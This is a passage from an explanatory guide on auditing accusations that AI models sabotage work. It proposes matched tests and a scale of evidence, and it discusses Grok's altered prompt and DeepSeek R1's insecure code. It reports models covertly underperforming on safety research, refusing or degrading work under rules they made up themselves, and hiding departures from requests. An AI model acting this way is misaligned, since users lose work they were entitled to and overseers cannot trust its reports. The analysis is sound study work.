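Notes the model wrote during the work are better evidence than confessions, since no accusation had prompted them. Kozloski's timestamped records are therefore stronger evidence than Schirano's admissions. A confession is still useful when it contains something checkable, such as the line of code at fault or the wording of an instruction.

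### A controlled test of the complaints

To find the cause, an auditor needs to test conditions where the explanations predict different results. Suppose Fable 5.2 writes slow chip code for a start-up's language model, and builds Keeper's filter incorrectly without disclosing this. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the auditor changes one condition.

| Change | Hidden policy against competitors | Skill weakened in training | Overcaution |
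|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same chip code as weather-forecasting software | Code improves | No change | Improves if the model's rule concerned AI research |
| Delete the model's self-made rules every few steps | No change | No change | Both tasks improve |
| Ask for a dating filter by hobby instead of skin tone | No change | No change | Filter works |

Automatic tests that the model cannot see should score each program for correctness and speed. The auditor should separately record whether the model's final report mentions every departure from the request.

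If Arbus's comparison is right, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 should do about equally well on kernel work, whoever the customer is. If Fable 5.2 matches Opus 5.5 on the weather version but falls far behind on the version for a competing language model, weaker skill cannot fully explain the gap.

The test needs hundreds of runs per condition to confirm a ten-point difference, and the runs must be long because overcaution supposedly appears only in long tasks. Some runs should use the accounts of people who complained, in case the cause depends on the customer. Good results on a new account would not rule out a problem with the service those people received.

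### Three other disputed effects

#### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on its own model, GPT-6 Astra, after staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the model completed about 10% of graded items when the instructions described coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they described matched tasks as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

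The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse those openly. The company did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

OpenAI could examine the weights, the training records and earlier versions of the model. If it still could not trace the cause of the behaviour, an outsider's failure to find an innocent explanation is very weak evidence that the developer intended it.

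In this case, a side effect of training is much more likely than intent, because the model was obstructing OpenAI's own staff and OpenAI published the result. But an outsider who had only the two percentages could have argued that OpenAI was quietly weakening safety research to speed up its products. People can invent a motive for almost any pattern after seeing it, so a pattern that matches a motive is stronger evidence of intent if the auditor wrote down beforehand where the effect should and should not appear.

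Here, as in Keeper's complaint, a model with apparent ethical objections seems to have done worse work without saying so. That makes Anthropic's explanation more believable, because another company has measured the same kind of behaviour without having wanted it.

#### DeepSeek's less secure code

CrowdStrike's 2025 finding about insecure code from DeepSeek's R1 fits a motive more closely. CrowdStrike gave R1 programming tasks with added details about who the code was for, such as their location. R1's programs had severe security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt had no political detail, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference.

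CrowdStrike tried 121 variations in wording, so the largest difference it found probably overstates the true effect. The cause of any effect matters more than its size. Flaws in software for Tibetan organisations could be sabotage that serves the Chinese state, or they could be a side effect of R1's censorship training. Both explanations predict flaws on the same subjects, so more tests of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

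CrowdStrike thought an unintended effect was more plausible than deliberate training to produce insecure code. Other research makes this credible by showing that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

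A researcher could test the side-effect explanation by training another open-weight model to avoid the same political subjects, with no code in the training data. If its programs for Tibetan customers also became less secure, censorship alone could explain the result. If they did not, the suspicion against DeepSeek would grow. The kind of flaw might also help show intent, since random omissions suggest carelessness, while the same obscure weakness repeated across many programs would be useful to an attacker who knew about it.

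#### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Elon Musk had promoted. When users asked why, Grok told some of them that its creators had instructed it to treat the claim as real. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its policies.

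The confession was roughly right in this case, presumably because the instruction was in the text Grok was reading. Users could not have known the confession was right until xAI confirmed the change.

xAI's statement settled that an instruction caused the replies. It did not settle who was responsible, because xAI did not name the person or publish the edit history. "Unauthorised" could describe a junior engineer with too much access or a senior person who ignored the rules.

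It was also the second time in three months that xAI had blamed one person for a prompt change that matched Musk's interests or views. The first incident does not settle whether the second explanation is true, but xAI had known since February that its reviews could miss such a change. After the second incident, it promised to publish its prompts, prevent unreviewed edits and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Even if one employee acted alone both times, the company is responsible for leaving the weakness in place.

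### A scale of evidence

The strength of a public statement should depend on how directly the evidence shows that the developer chose the behaviour. The table applies this to the dishwasher example.

| Level | What the auditor has | What the auditor may say | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural difference | A difference that recurs under matched conditions | "In these tests, the assistant chose Brand A ten points more often than Brand B." | "The company promotes Brand A." |
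| 2. Selectivity that matches a motive | An effect that appears where the beneficiary gains and disappears elsewhere, as predicted in advance | "The pattern fits the company's financial interest, and popularity does not explain it." | "The company designed it." |
| 3. Recovered instruction | Verified text or code that calls for the behaviour | "The product contained an instruction to list Brand A first." | "Management ordered it." |
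| 4. Internal record | A dated approval, a contract or a specific admission | "The company decided on 3 March to favour Brand A and did not tell users." | Claims about people whom the record does not mention |

The scale measures evidence that the developer chose the behaviour, so the auditor still needs separate evidence that the behaviour reached users. In the WhatsApp case, a careful auditor would report that the company told its chatbot not to recommend a regulator, without claiming that the chatbot had kept anyone from complaining.

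GPT-6 Astra's gap is at level 1 and would stay there however many times OpenAI repeated the test, because the effect works against the developer. CrowdStrike's result is between levels 1 and 2 because the pattern fits a motive, but the main innocent explanation has not been ruled out. The "white genocide" replies are at level 3 because xAI confirmed the instruction. They would reach level 4 only with a record of who approved it.

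Most of the November complaints against Claude do not reach level 1, because nobody has published a matched comparison. Kozloski's records, if authentic, show that Claude departed from instructions in one project and concealed it. A journalist could fairly write that several developers report faulty work by Claude, that Anthropic denies training it to sabotage anyone, and that Anthropic acknowledges limiting some AI research skills in training. The evidence does not support writing "Anthropic sabotages its customers", which implies intent. Readers may take "Claude sabotaged Keeper's code" as blaming either the model or the company, so the writer should say which.

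Careless wording also carries a legal risk. If a company sues for defamation in England, it must first show serious financial loss, and the defendant then generally has to prove that the statement was true. In the United States, the company usually has to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern was false. In either country, a report of what the tests measured is much easier to defend than a claim about what managers were thinking.

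New evidence can also move a finding down the scale. If deleting the rules Claude made on its own always repaired Keeper's filter, Kozloski could still fairly complain that the model hid what it had done, but he would have to withdraw any suggestion that Anthropic had planned it.
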